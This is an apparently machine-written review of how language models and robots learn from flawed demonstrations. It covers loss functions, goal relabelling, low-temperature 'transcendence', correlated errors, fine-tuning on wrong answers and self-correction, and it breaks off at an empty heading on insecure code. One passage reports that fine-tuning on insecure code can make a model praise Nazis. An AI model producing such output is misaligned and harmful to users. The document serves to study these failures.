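# Learning from flawed demonstrations: what language models inherit, and what goal relabelling can repair

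## Demonstrations, goals and kinds of flaw

Learning from flawed demonstrations is a problem in machine learning that arises whenever developers train a model to copy behaviour that contains mistakes, which is nearly always the case for language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns these probabilities from examples, first from an enormous body of text and later from a smaller set of requests paired with responses. People wrote much of this material, and it includes misspellings, superstitions, tasks abandoned halfway and clear instructions for doing harm.

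A *demonstration* is a recorded example of behaviour, by a person or a model, that developers train a model to imitate. *Imitation learning*, also called behaviour cloning, means training a model to predict the demonstrator's next action or word. In robotics, for example, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the arm's control program learns to predict the person's next movement. Text generation is a special case of imitation learning, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains. The next word is the action, and the prompt plus the text so far is the situation.

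### What the training loss measures

Training adjusts the model to make a single number, the *loss*, as small as possible. Write x for the prompt and a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on for the words the demonstrator produced. The loss on one demonstration is

loss = −log p(a₁ | x) − log p(a₂ | x, a₁) − log p(a₃ | x, a₁, a₂) − …

where p(a₂ | x, a₁) is the probability the model gives to the second word after the prompt and the first word. If the model gives the recorded word a probability of 0.9, that word adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The way to a low loss is to expect whatever the demonstrator did, and the formula has no term for whether the demonstrator was right.

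Suppose 100 passages in the training text describe the effect of cracking your knuckles, and 70 say it causes arthritis while 30 say it does little. A model minimises its average loss on that answer, at about 0.61, by giving arthritis a probability of 0.7 and the true answer 0.3. If it gave the true answer 0.99 instead, its average loss would be about 3.2, and further training would raise the probability of the false answer.

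This first stage, on the large body of text, is called *pretraining*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat the ideal result of pretraining as a model whose probabilities match the distribution of its training text. That distribution includes the text's errors, and they list "garbage in, garbage out" among the reasons why pretrained models produce falsehoods. They also prove that a model trained this way should make certain errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so if a fifth of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. No repair to the demonstrations would remove these errors, because the demonstrations don't contain them.

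*Supervised fine-tuning* usually follows pretraining and trains the model further to imitate example responses to prompts. If asked "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned one answers. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, the loss is the same as in pretraining except that trainers mask the prompt. The prompt's words don't count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce responses but not to predict prompts.

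The demonstrators have also changed. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, sets of as few as 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results, but large sets of machine-generated examples now work best on most tasks. Most experiments on relabelling flawed examples also use models' attempts, so their results may not apply to human mistakes.

### The prompt as a goal

A *policy* is the rule, here a trained model, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. People want different things in the same situation, though, so a useful policy needs one more input. A *goal-conditioned policy* has the form

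p(action | situation, goal)

and its probabilities can change when the goal changes, even if the situation stays exactly as it was.

A language model that follows instructions already has this form. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat the instruction as the goal, the input text and the words generated so far as the situation, and the next word as the action. In one of their examples, the instruction is to give the sentiment of the sentence "I like this movie.", and "Positive" is a good response. The same response would be wrong if the instruction were to translate the sentence into French.

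So a response is good or bad relative to a prompt. With prompt masking, the fine-tuning loss covers only the response, and the prompt serves as the condition. A trainer can therefore change what the response is an example of by rewriting the prompt and leaving the response as it is.

### A mug on a fridge

A household task in *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the goal matters. The agent is a small language model acting in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home. The agent writes an action, and the simulator returns a sentence describing the result. The instruction was to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. The agent went to the microwave, which was closed. Later it took a mug from the coffee machine and put the mug in or on the fridge (the simulator uses one phrase for both). The full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task is called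 a *trajectory*.

The trajectory fails under its instruction. A cool-and-place task requires the agent to pick up an object of the right type, cool it at the fridge, and deliver it to the right destination. The agent picked up a mug instead of a cup and left it at the fridge instead of in a cabinet. A plain placing task requires only that the agent find an object of the named type, pick it up, and put it down at the named place, so the same actions would have succeeded if the goal had been "put a mug on a fridge". The *intended goal* is what someone asked the demonstrator to do, here the cup in the cabinet, and the *achieved goal* is what the trajectory accomplished, here the mug on the fridge.

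In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) state the general principle that every trajectory is a successful demonstration for the state it actually reaches. They define success only by whether the agent is at the goal when the attempt ends, so detours are not penalised. A trajectory that visits the microwave before leaving a mug on the fridge therefore counts as a successful demonstration of putting the mug there, even though someone with only that goal would have had no reason to visit the microwave.

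### Four kinds of flaw

The mug on the fridge is a failed attempt at a reasonable aim, but demonstrations can go wrong in other ways. The HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, sorts human failures by what the person intended. A slip is an action that does not go as planned, a mistake is a wrong action that the person believes is right, and a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. For training a model, it helps to group flaws slightly differently, into random slips, shared misconceptions, failed or roundabout attempts at a good aim, and competent pursuit of a bad aim.

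A random slip happens when someone knows what she wants to do but does something else by accident, such as pressing the wrong button on the microwave when heating soup. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, model such errors as a = a* + ε, where a* is the action the person meant to show, a is the action they actually showed, and ε is an error that varies from one moment to the next. Their main example is a robot arm that learns air hockey from people who sometimes miss the puck. An arm that copies them faithfully may learn to hit the puck only some of the time. Independent slips at least vary, so the next person to heat soup will probably press the right button or a different wrong one.

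People who share a misconception tend to write the same wrong thing, such as that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, use the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that has high probability under the model's training text. They asked four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. They explain the difference by saying that a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the folklore in it.

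The mirror answers illustrate that explanation but don't prove it. Lin and colleagues kept many of their questions because the largest GPT-3 did not reliably get them right, so some of its errors may come from odd phrasing rather than imitation, as they acknowledge. Kalai and colleagues also note that the training stages after pretraining reduce common misconceptions.

A visitor looking for the railway station takes a wrong turn and ends up at the museum, or reaches the station after an hour's detour. Like the mug example, this is a failed or roundabout attempt at a good aim, and much of the route may have been sensible. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) looked at how much is worth saving in the failed runs of software-repair agents, language models that try to fix bugs in code. Reading 20 trajectories by hand, they classed at most 24% of the steps in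 failed runs as mistakes. They then had a stronger language model judge 5,000 failed runs and 5,000 successful ones, and it marked 7.1% of steps as harmful in the failures and 4.1% in the successes. Both figures are probably too low, because the model identified only 28% of the harmful steps in a check against human labels. Even so, most of the work in a failed run seems to be competent.

A demonstration can also be flawed because its aim is bad, even if it is carried out competently. A burglar who picks a lock in ten seconds without scratching it makes no slip, has true beliefs about locks, and gets in. A filter that keeps successful demonstrations and discards failures would keep this one.

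Real demonstrations combine these flaws. A false belief about where the cups are can cause a failed attempt, and a burglar can also make mistakes. The distinction still matters because a method that deals with one flaw may not fix another, so any proposed remedy needs testing against all four examples: the wrong button, the knuckles, the wrong turn and the burglar.

### What a trainer can do with a flawed example

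A trainer who has a flawed demonstration in hand can do one of four things with it.

- Imitate it: leave it in the training set and apply the ordinary loss.
- Discard it: take it out, so that it has no effect on the model.
- Penalise it: train the model to give the flawed words or actions a lower probability.
- Relabel it: keep the behaviour and change the goal or context attached to it, so that the example becomes a true answer to a different request.

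*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of imitation, filtering and the penalty as training objectives, for text that contained insults, private data or badly formatted code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line. Imitation maximises log p for all the text. Filtering does the same but leaves out any document whose average score falls below a threshold. The penalty maximises log(1 − p) for each word in a low-scoring passage, which lowers p. A fourth objective puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before every sentence or line, and the developer later starts the model off with the "good" marker. This is a simple form of *context swapping*, which keeps a flawed response and changes the prompt or label around it to describe or request the flaw. The mug example needs the other form of relabelling, *hindsight relabelling*,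 which replaces the intended goal with an achieved one.

Developers training agents usually discard failed attempts. They collect many attempts at each task, keep those that passed a final test and fine-tune on them. This method is simple but wasteful on hard tasks. Slinko and colleagues drew on a collection of about 25,000 software-repair runs, 61% of which were failures.

Their experiment also shows how imitating failures affects performance. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 successful runs, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, from 7.0% to 30.9%. Adding 5,000 failed runs to the training set lowered the score to 28.5%. Training on the failed runs alone also gave 28.5%, averaged over three training runs, so the model improved nearly as much from the failures as from the successes.

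Slinko and colleagues got the best result, 32.2%, by keeping the failed runs whole as context but removing from the loss the steps that the judge had marked as harmful. The gain over discarding the failed runs is small, at 1.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). Masking the marked steps in the successful runs as well lowered the score to 29.4%, so the judge may have marked some useful steps as harmful.

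Penalising a flawed demonstration lets the model learn something from the flaw itself. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during a critical phase of training, one additional negative example can improve a model's accuracy ten times as much as one additional positive example. But making one action less likely doesn't determine which other action should become more likely. Penalising the whole mug trajectory would also make the agent less likely to take a mug from the coffee machine, even though that step is fine when somebody wants a mug.

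In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) justifies relabelling by arguing that a trajectory that fails goal A is often a correct demonstration for some other goal B. This works very well for the mug on the fridge but badly for the burglar. An accurate label for his demonstration is "open this door without the key", and a model trained on that label and demonstration learns to pick locks on request.

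## When a model can outperform the people it imitates

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model that learns by copying people, mistakes included, can outperform all of them, with chess as the main example. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, such a model can at best match the most skilled person it copies. In the paper, "transcendence" means earning a higher average reward than any of the demonstrators. The reward is a score for each action, such as 1 for a right move and 0 for a wrong one.

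### Why an imitator should not beat its best teacher

Suppose k people demonstrate a task. Write fᵢ(a | x) for the probability that person i takes action a in situation x, and suppose each person is equally likely to have supplied any given example. The examples then follow the average of the k people:

f̄(a | x) = (f₁(a | x) + f₂(a | x) + … + f_k(a | x)) / k

The argument has three steps.

1. The model with the lowest possible loss equals this average, just as the model in the knuckle example settled on 0.7 and 0.3.
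2. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities. In any situation it is the sum, over all actions, of probability times reward, so averaging people's probabilities also averages their rewards.
3. An average is never higher than its highest member. Sampling from the model means picking each action with the probability the model gives it, so the expected reward can't exceed the best demonstrator's.

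For example, if three chess players find the right move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that imitates all three finds it 60% of the time. More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern.

### How each step can fail

The model may not equal the average of its demonstrators. The assumption that it does relies on the ordinary imitation loss, which pushes a model to cover everything its demonstrators do, including the rare things. Some methods of *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns from another (the teacher), instead push the student towards the most common outputs. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) suggests this is one reason its students tended to outperform their teachers.

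In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), student models attempted household tasks in ALFWorld and learned from the probabilities a teacher model assigned to their actions. At their peak, students from two model families solved 57.4% of the tasks their teachers usually failed, and still solved over 93% of those their teachers usually solved. But these students got feedback on their own attempts, so they did more than imitate recorded demonstrations.

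Even with the ordinary loss, the model can differ from an equal average of the people it imitates. Some people may supply more of the examples on certain subjects, or the model may have to generalise to a situation missing from its training data.

Linearity holds for a single attempt, but not if the model gets several attempts and only the best one counts. If Ann always solves crosswords and never sudokus, while Ben does the opposite, each of them solves half of an equal mix of puzzles, however often they retry. A model that imitates both picks Ann's way or Ben's way at random on each attempt, so it solves half of the puzzles with one attempt but three quarters with two.

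Finally, a developer doesn't have to sample from the model's probabilities unchanged. One option is success conditioning, in which the model acts as the demonstrators did in attempts that succeeded. Another is to have the model always take its most likely action.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

Language models have a setting called the *temperature*, written τ, which changes the probabilities before the model picks a word. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

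p_τ(a | x) = p(a | x)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b | x)^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Below 1, likely actions become likelier, and close to 0 the model almost always takes the most likely one. Because the model's probabilities are an average over the demonstrators, that action would win a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though the winner only needs more votes than any other action, not more than half.

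Whether the vote helps depends on how people's mistakes are distributed. Suppose demonstrators choose the right move 40% of the time and each of six wrong moves 10% of the time. Ordinary sampling is right 40% of the time, but taking the most likely move is right every time. If demonstrators instead make the same wrong move the other 60% of the time, sampling is still right 40% of the time, but taking the most likely move is always wrong.

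| Temperature | How often the model is right if mistakes are spread over six moves | How often it is right if everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

So a low temperature, which removes random slips, makes shared errors more common. A model trained on the 100 knuckle passages would give the true answer 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost never at a temperature near 0.

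Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing the most likely action beats the best demonstrator on average, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature. A model can therefore outperform the only person it learned from if that person sometimes acts perfectly and otherwise picks an action at random, because the random picks are spread evenly and the best action remains the most likely. The most likely action can also be the right one when few demonstrators know it. If one player in ten knows the right move and the other nine guess evenly among 30 legal moves, each wrong move gets 3% of the total and the right move gets 13%.

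But a vote can fail even when most people are right. If 60% of players choose good moves but split evenly between three of them, each good move gets 20%, and a blunder chosen by the other 40% wins. If a developer fine-tunes a model only on wrong answers, the examples contain no right answer for a vote to pick. Voting also doesn't correct bad aims, so a model trained to imitate many burglars might, at a low temperature, pick locks more reliably than any of them.

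### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The full collection held about a billion games from January to October 2023. The researchers trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models received no board positions, rules or player ratings.

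Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine whose ratings Zhang and colleagues had estimated from games on Lichess. A model lost a game if it made no legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, although elsewhere Zhang and colleagues put the 1000-cap model nearer 1450. Both models beat their caps only at low temperatures. The model with a cap of 1500 did not beat its cap.

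Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, a vote over their moves should help most at those moments. The results fit this. In 100 games by the 1000-cap model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

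Zhang and colleagues think the 1500-cap model failed because its training data were less diverse. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. They measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times, and the variety fell as the cap rose. This is some evidence for their explanation, but it compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. It's also possible that such a small model, playing without being shown the board, struggles to get much past 1500 whatever data it learns from.

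Other chess research suggests that many human blunders are scattered. According to *Maia-2* (2024), which presents a model of human play, bad moves are harder to predict than good ones because they can be more random. *Otter* (2026) reports that a similar model favours sensible moves even where the player blundered, because blunders are rare.

But some errors have a pattern. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found common positions in which stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones, which is hard to explain as random slips. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia, a model that imitates human players, with the engine Leela, and found that Maia had most of the human biases tested, including a preference for captures and checks.

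Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. They didn't compare the models with individual people in that experiment, so it doesn't show that the models outperformed their demonstrators. They add that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### Learning from whoever knows

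A vote works best when many people answer the same question and make independent errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill denoising* and describe two other ways for a model to outperform its demonstrators. In *skill selection*, the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. In *skill generalisation*, it combines pieces of knowledge that no single person has all of.

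They tested all three with invented facts, so the models couldn't already know the answers. They took the structure of a network of real facts, gave everything in it a fictional name, and created simulated experts who wrote simple paragraphs about it. In the denoising experiment, each expert had a fixed chance of believing the true version of each fact. Otherwise, the expert believed a false version that used a different name of the same type, such as the wrong country. Abreu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the paragraphs.

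With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. An accuracy of 20% was enough because Abreu and colleagues drew each expert's errors independently. For each fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were spread over many false answers. If those 80 had shared one false belief, the model would have learned that belief instead.

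Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often do share misconceptions, and they offer skill selection as a way round the problem. For two people, a and b, they prove that a model can outperform both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is the reward that a expects in situation x, g(a | x) is the share of the examples of x that come from a, and E is the average over the situations in the test. In other words, people must tend to supply more of the examples in the areas where they are better.

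Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cooking 30% of the time, and a cook is the reverse. Both score 60% on a test split equally between the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates both is right 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), even at a temperature of 1. If they write equally about both subjects, the model scores 60%, and if each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, it scores 42%. For the model to outperform both people, those who know more about a subject must tend to write more about it, but this isn't enough. If the lawyer knew more than the cook about everything and wrote more about everything, the model would still do worse than the lawyer.

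In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave the experts different strengths. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts. It did better when the experts kept more closely to subjects they knew. As described, though, the procedure corrupted each expert's facts separately, so the experiment doesn't test whether a few experts can overcome a misconception that everyone else shares. For the model to get cracked knuckles right, the people who know better would probably have to write more than all the others, or the others would have to keep quiet.

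Skill generalisation proved harder. One expert might know who wrote a book, and another might know where that writer was born. The model has to say where the book's author was born, which neither expert could. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of such questions right, against 20% for a method that guesses from simple word associations. Training on more varied phrasings raised its score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. This shows that a model can combine correct knowledge, but the experts wrote nothing false, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can repair mistakes.

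### Do people's mistakes look like random noise?

Robotics offers some of the most direct evidence on this, because researchers can watch people make mistakes. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, collected 1,200 demonstrations from 15 people with no robotics experience, who steered simulated and real robots with a phone app. Sojib and Begum argue that human errors don't resemble the random actions researchers often insert into an expert's run to simulate them. Beginners who struggle with the controls wander, retry and knock things over, and some never finish.

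These errors greatly reduce performance. When Sojib and Begum replaced a fifth of the expert demonstrations with beginners' failed attempts, the robot's success rate fell from 99% to 71% at lifting a block and from 100% to zero at closing a drawer. Attempts in which the beginner struggled but eventually succeeded were about as harmful.

One reason is that a struggling person may stay in the same place for a long time. Suppose 80 experts each push a drawer once, while 20 beginners each fumble at it ten times. The recording holds 80 good actions and 200 fumbles. If the fumbles resemble one another, the most common action is a fumble, even though four fifths of the people were right.

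Sojib and Begum also tested BCND, an existing method that repeatedly retrains a robot to favour the most common actions. It never succeeded on three of the five tasks. However, it also did worse than plain imitation on three other tasks with artificial random errors, which it should have handled well, so its failure is weak evidence about human errors in particular.

In a better comparison, Sagheb and Losey tested BCND on demonstrations from 20 people and on artificial ones with several types of noise. BCND sometimes performed best when the artificial demonstrator usually acted perfectly and occasionally at random, but their own method did better on the real people's demonstrations. Their method assumes that a person may have meant an action close to the recorded one, and it looks for a simple, consistent policy that stays near what people did. In their air hockey experiment, robots trained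 this way hit the puck more often than robots trained with BCND or ordinary imitation. The method suits people who hit the puck slightly off-centre, but it can't help much if the intended action is far from the recorded one.

Whole demonstrations do seem to go wrong in different ways, and competent ones with a bad aim look more like good demonstrations than beginners' failures do. Sojib and Begum built a filter that discards the demonstrations that fit worst with the rest. When given the proportion to discard, it missed 15 of 104 failed attempts by beginners and 27 of 104 demonstrations in which the demonstrator did the wrong thing on purpose, such as picking up a spoon efficiently and throwing it on the table.

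This kind of filter also needs most of the demonstrations to be good, and those from beginners may not be. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) later worked with five other beginners in *Good in Bad (GiB)* and found many of the beginners' demonstrations so flawed that robots trained on them often never succeeded. To test their method, they mixed in a larger number of expert demonstrations.

People may also share an error because they share a tool. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach a robot arm by guiding it by hand, with a joystick and with gestures. Most failures came from clumsy handling rather than misunderstanding the goal, and the kind of clumsiness depended on the device. Joystick users had to break each motion into separate steps, and gesture users made messy movements when trying to turn the gripper precisely. Adding more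 joystick users wouldn't cancel out the joystick's effect. In *I Know What You Meant* (2020), people couldn't show the full motion they wanted, and a robot designed on the assumption that they could learned worse behaviour.

Pooling demonstrations can still help with some physical limitations. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes people who had trouble showing a robot how to keep a cup close to the table. The robot couldn't easily infer the aim from one demonstration, but 12 together made it much clearer.

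People can also disagree because more than one answer is valid. In *CrowdMAPS*, Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people, most of them new to robot arms, to suggest what a robot should do next from recorded positions. The researchers checked every suggestion and accepted between 51% and 98%, depending on the task. Training on ten valid actions per position instead of one raised the average success rate from 38.7% to 74.2%. A vote that kept only the most popular action would discard the other valid ones.

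Mistakes can even be useful if the demonstrator then corrects them. In *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016), demonstrators dropped objects and bumped into shelves, then tried again. These demonstrations gave the robot examples of recovery that flawless ones would have lacked, and it learned to recover from its own errors.

### When the demonstrators are models

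Many demonstrators are now language models, which often learn from similar text and so may make the same mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much this weakens a vote. If γ measures the correlation between voters, then n voters produce a vote about as stable as one among

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and no number of extra voters can take the total above ten. If the shared influences only add noise, a large vote still finds the truth eventually. But if some questions lead most of the voters astray together, the vote will keep getting those questions wrong.

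*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found this kind of error in practice. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

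## What fine-tuning on wrong or harmful examples does to language models

Researchers can study what a model learns from flawed examples by adding the flaws on purpose and varying their number and kind. Some of the results look contradictory. A few wrong answers seem to ruin one model but leave another unharmed. Training on insecure code can make a model praise Nazis, but the same code doesn't have this effect on ordinary tests if the users in the training examples asked for insecure code.

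### How much wrong data a model tolerates

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers about code, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the answers in each set wrong. A judge model rated each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 new questions on the same subject. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that even 10% wrong answers caused a dramatic drop in both skill and safety.

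Their detailed ratings don't support this. With 10% obviously wrong answers in the training set, the judge rated none of the finance, health or legal answers poor or dangerous. It rated 3% of the code answers that badly, compared with 4% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. The share of excellent answers fell, for instance from 89% to 16% in finance, but the judge rated nearly all the rest good.

Even this loss may have little to do with the errors. Ouyang and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on correct answers alone, and instead used the original GPT-4o as their case with no wrong answers. In finance, 16% of the fine-tuned model's answers were excellent when a tenth of the training set was wrong, and 17% were when half of it was. If the errors had caused the loss, removing most of them should have reduced it. It seems more likely that the model picked up the style of the training answers and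 that the judge preferred GPT-4o's own style.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, ran a similar experiment with mathematics and a much weaker model. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, solved 12% of 500 competition problems before fine-tuning. A larger Gemma model wrote step-by-step solutions for the training set. The researchers mixed solutions that reached the right answer with wholly flawed ones, full of made-up formulas. When 25% of the solutions were flawed, Gemma-2-2B solved 18% of the problems after training, compared with 17% after training on correct solutions written by people.

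| Share of wrong training examples | GPT-4o: finance answers rated excellent | GPT-4o: finance answers rated poor or dangerous | Gemma-2-2B: maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% (not fine-tuned) | 0% (not fine-tuned) | 23% |
| 10% | 16% | 0% | not tested |
| 25% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| 50% | 17% | 10% | 14% |
| 75% | 6% | 57% | 12% |
| 90% | 2% | 84% | not tested |
| 100% | not tested | not tested | 8% |

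Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from differences in what they measured and compared. If we count only bad answers, GPT-4o also tolerated 25% wrong examples. The flawed solutions did harm Gemma, which solved 23% of the problems when all the machine-written solutions it was trained on had right answers. The mixture matched the human-written solutions only because training on those improved the model so little. A gap of one percentage point is also just five problems, too few to show which set was better.

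A model's starting ability probably matters as well. GPT-4o already gave acceptable answers to at least 96% of the questions in every subject, so fine-tuning could make it much worse but only slightly better. Gemma failed most of its problems, so the sound three-quarters of its training set could help it more than the flawed quarter hurt it.

The type of error may also differ. Much of the bad advice from the fine-tuned GPT-4o is similar, telling people not to see a doctor, not to hire a tax adviser or not to worry about a drink-driving charge. If the training answers were similar too, their errors followed a simple shared rule, while made-up formulas have no rule in common. Both groups also had their models always choose the most likely next word, which can hide a flaw until the flawed word becomes the most likely one. That might be why only 10% of the answers were bad even when half the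 finance examples were wrong. Neither group ran the other's experiment on its own model, so all of these explanations are inferences.

### Why a wrong solution can still teach

Chandra and colleagues got the wholly flawed solutions by telling a model to write nonsense. They also trained on real failures, in which the larger Gemma model had tried to solve a problem and got the wrong answer. Gemma-2-2B solved 19% of the competition problems after training only on these failures. The effect was bigger on school-level word problems, where the model solved 40% after training on 594 failed solutions, compared with 38% after training on solutions with right answers and 29% after training on solutions written by people.

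One reason is that a failed solution contains many correct steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten failed solutions by the larger Gemma model and found only minor problems in six, such as an arithmetic error in a sound approach. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with the right answer.

In one of these, a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. There are nine possible programmes, three with both maths courses and six with only one. The model counted each of the first three programmes three times and missed the other six, so it still got nine. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this solution and discard one with sound reasoning but an error in the last line.

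The kind of error in a training example matters more than whether the final answer is correct. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that models cope with many isolated miscalculations but suffer from even a few logical errors that corrupt every later step. Slinko and colleagues' software-repair agents learned nearly as much from failed runs as from successful ones, which fits this finding.

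The other reason is that the machine-written solutions were already close in style to what Gemma-2-2B would have produced, so the model had less to learn about wording and layout. At the start of training, its loss was 0.86 on the human-written solutions and under 0.6 on the machine-written ones, including the nonsense. To test this explanation, Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B, and from 30% to 37% for a version with 9 billion parameters.

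But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable than the originals. *Perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 4.00 to 3.87. The larger model may also have made some steps clearer, in which case familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

Correctness matters more when the correct and incorrect examples share a style. In the game Countdown, players combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of these puzzles after training on a larger model's successes and 16% after training on its failures, and two other small models showed a similar gap. The failed attempts obeyed the rules of the game. A calculation that reaches 37 when the target is 40 would be correct if the target were 37, but the training examples kept the original target.

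### Mistakes followed by corrections

Robots can learn to recover from errors by imitating people who correct their own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could learn the same skill from mistakes inserted by a program. They used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and small sudoku puzzles.

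Wu and colleagues started from correct worked solutions and altered a fifth of them. In each of these, a program inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before one to four of the original steps. For example, a solution might give 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, then the exclamation, then the correct sum of 96,252. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss so the model wouldn't learn to make them. They also trained a second version of each model on correct solutions only.

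The altered solutions helped very little. In multiplication, accuracy rose by less than five percentage points for every model. In sudoku it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

The models had learned to detect inserted errors but mostly failed to detect natural ones, those made by the version trained on correct solutions. On sudoku, the Qwen model detected 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it detected 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

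Wu and colleagues checked whether unrealistic errors could explain the result. For each of 100 natural errors in multiplication, they had the program generate 10,000 errors at the same point, and it reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. The program's errors do differ from natural ones in where they fall. Natural errors fall where the model itself predicts the wrong number. The program places errors at random, mostly in steps that the model would have got right, so the wrong number conflicts with the model's prediction. The repeated mistakes fit this explanation, although Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

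Genuine corrections may work better. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The *blind spot* compares how often the model then reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors attributed to the user but only 20% of those attributed to itself, its blind spot is 75%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. These models could evidently correct many of the errors, since they did so when the errors were attributed to the user.

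Tsui traces the blind spot to a gap in the training data. People tidy up the example answers they write, and in several common fine-tuning sets the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "hold on". Tsui fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from models that reason at length and often correct themselves, which cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the average blind spot by 89%.

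Polished demonstrations can also be flawed, because they leave out how people recover from errors. But Tsui tested the fine-tuned model on errors that someone else had put in its answer. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment also did well on such errors but missed the natural ones. When Tsui gave models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

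### Insecure code and its spread to other subjects

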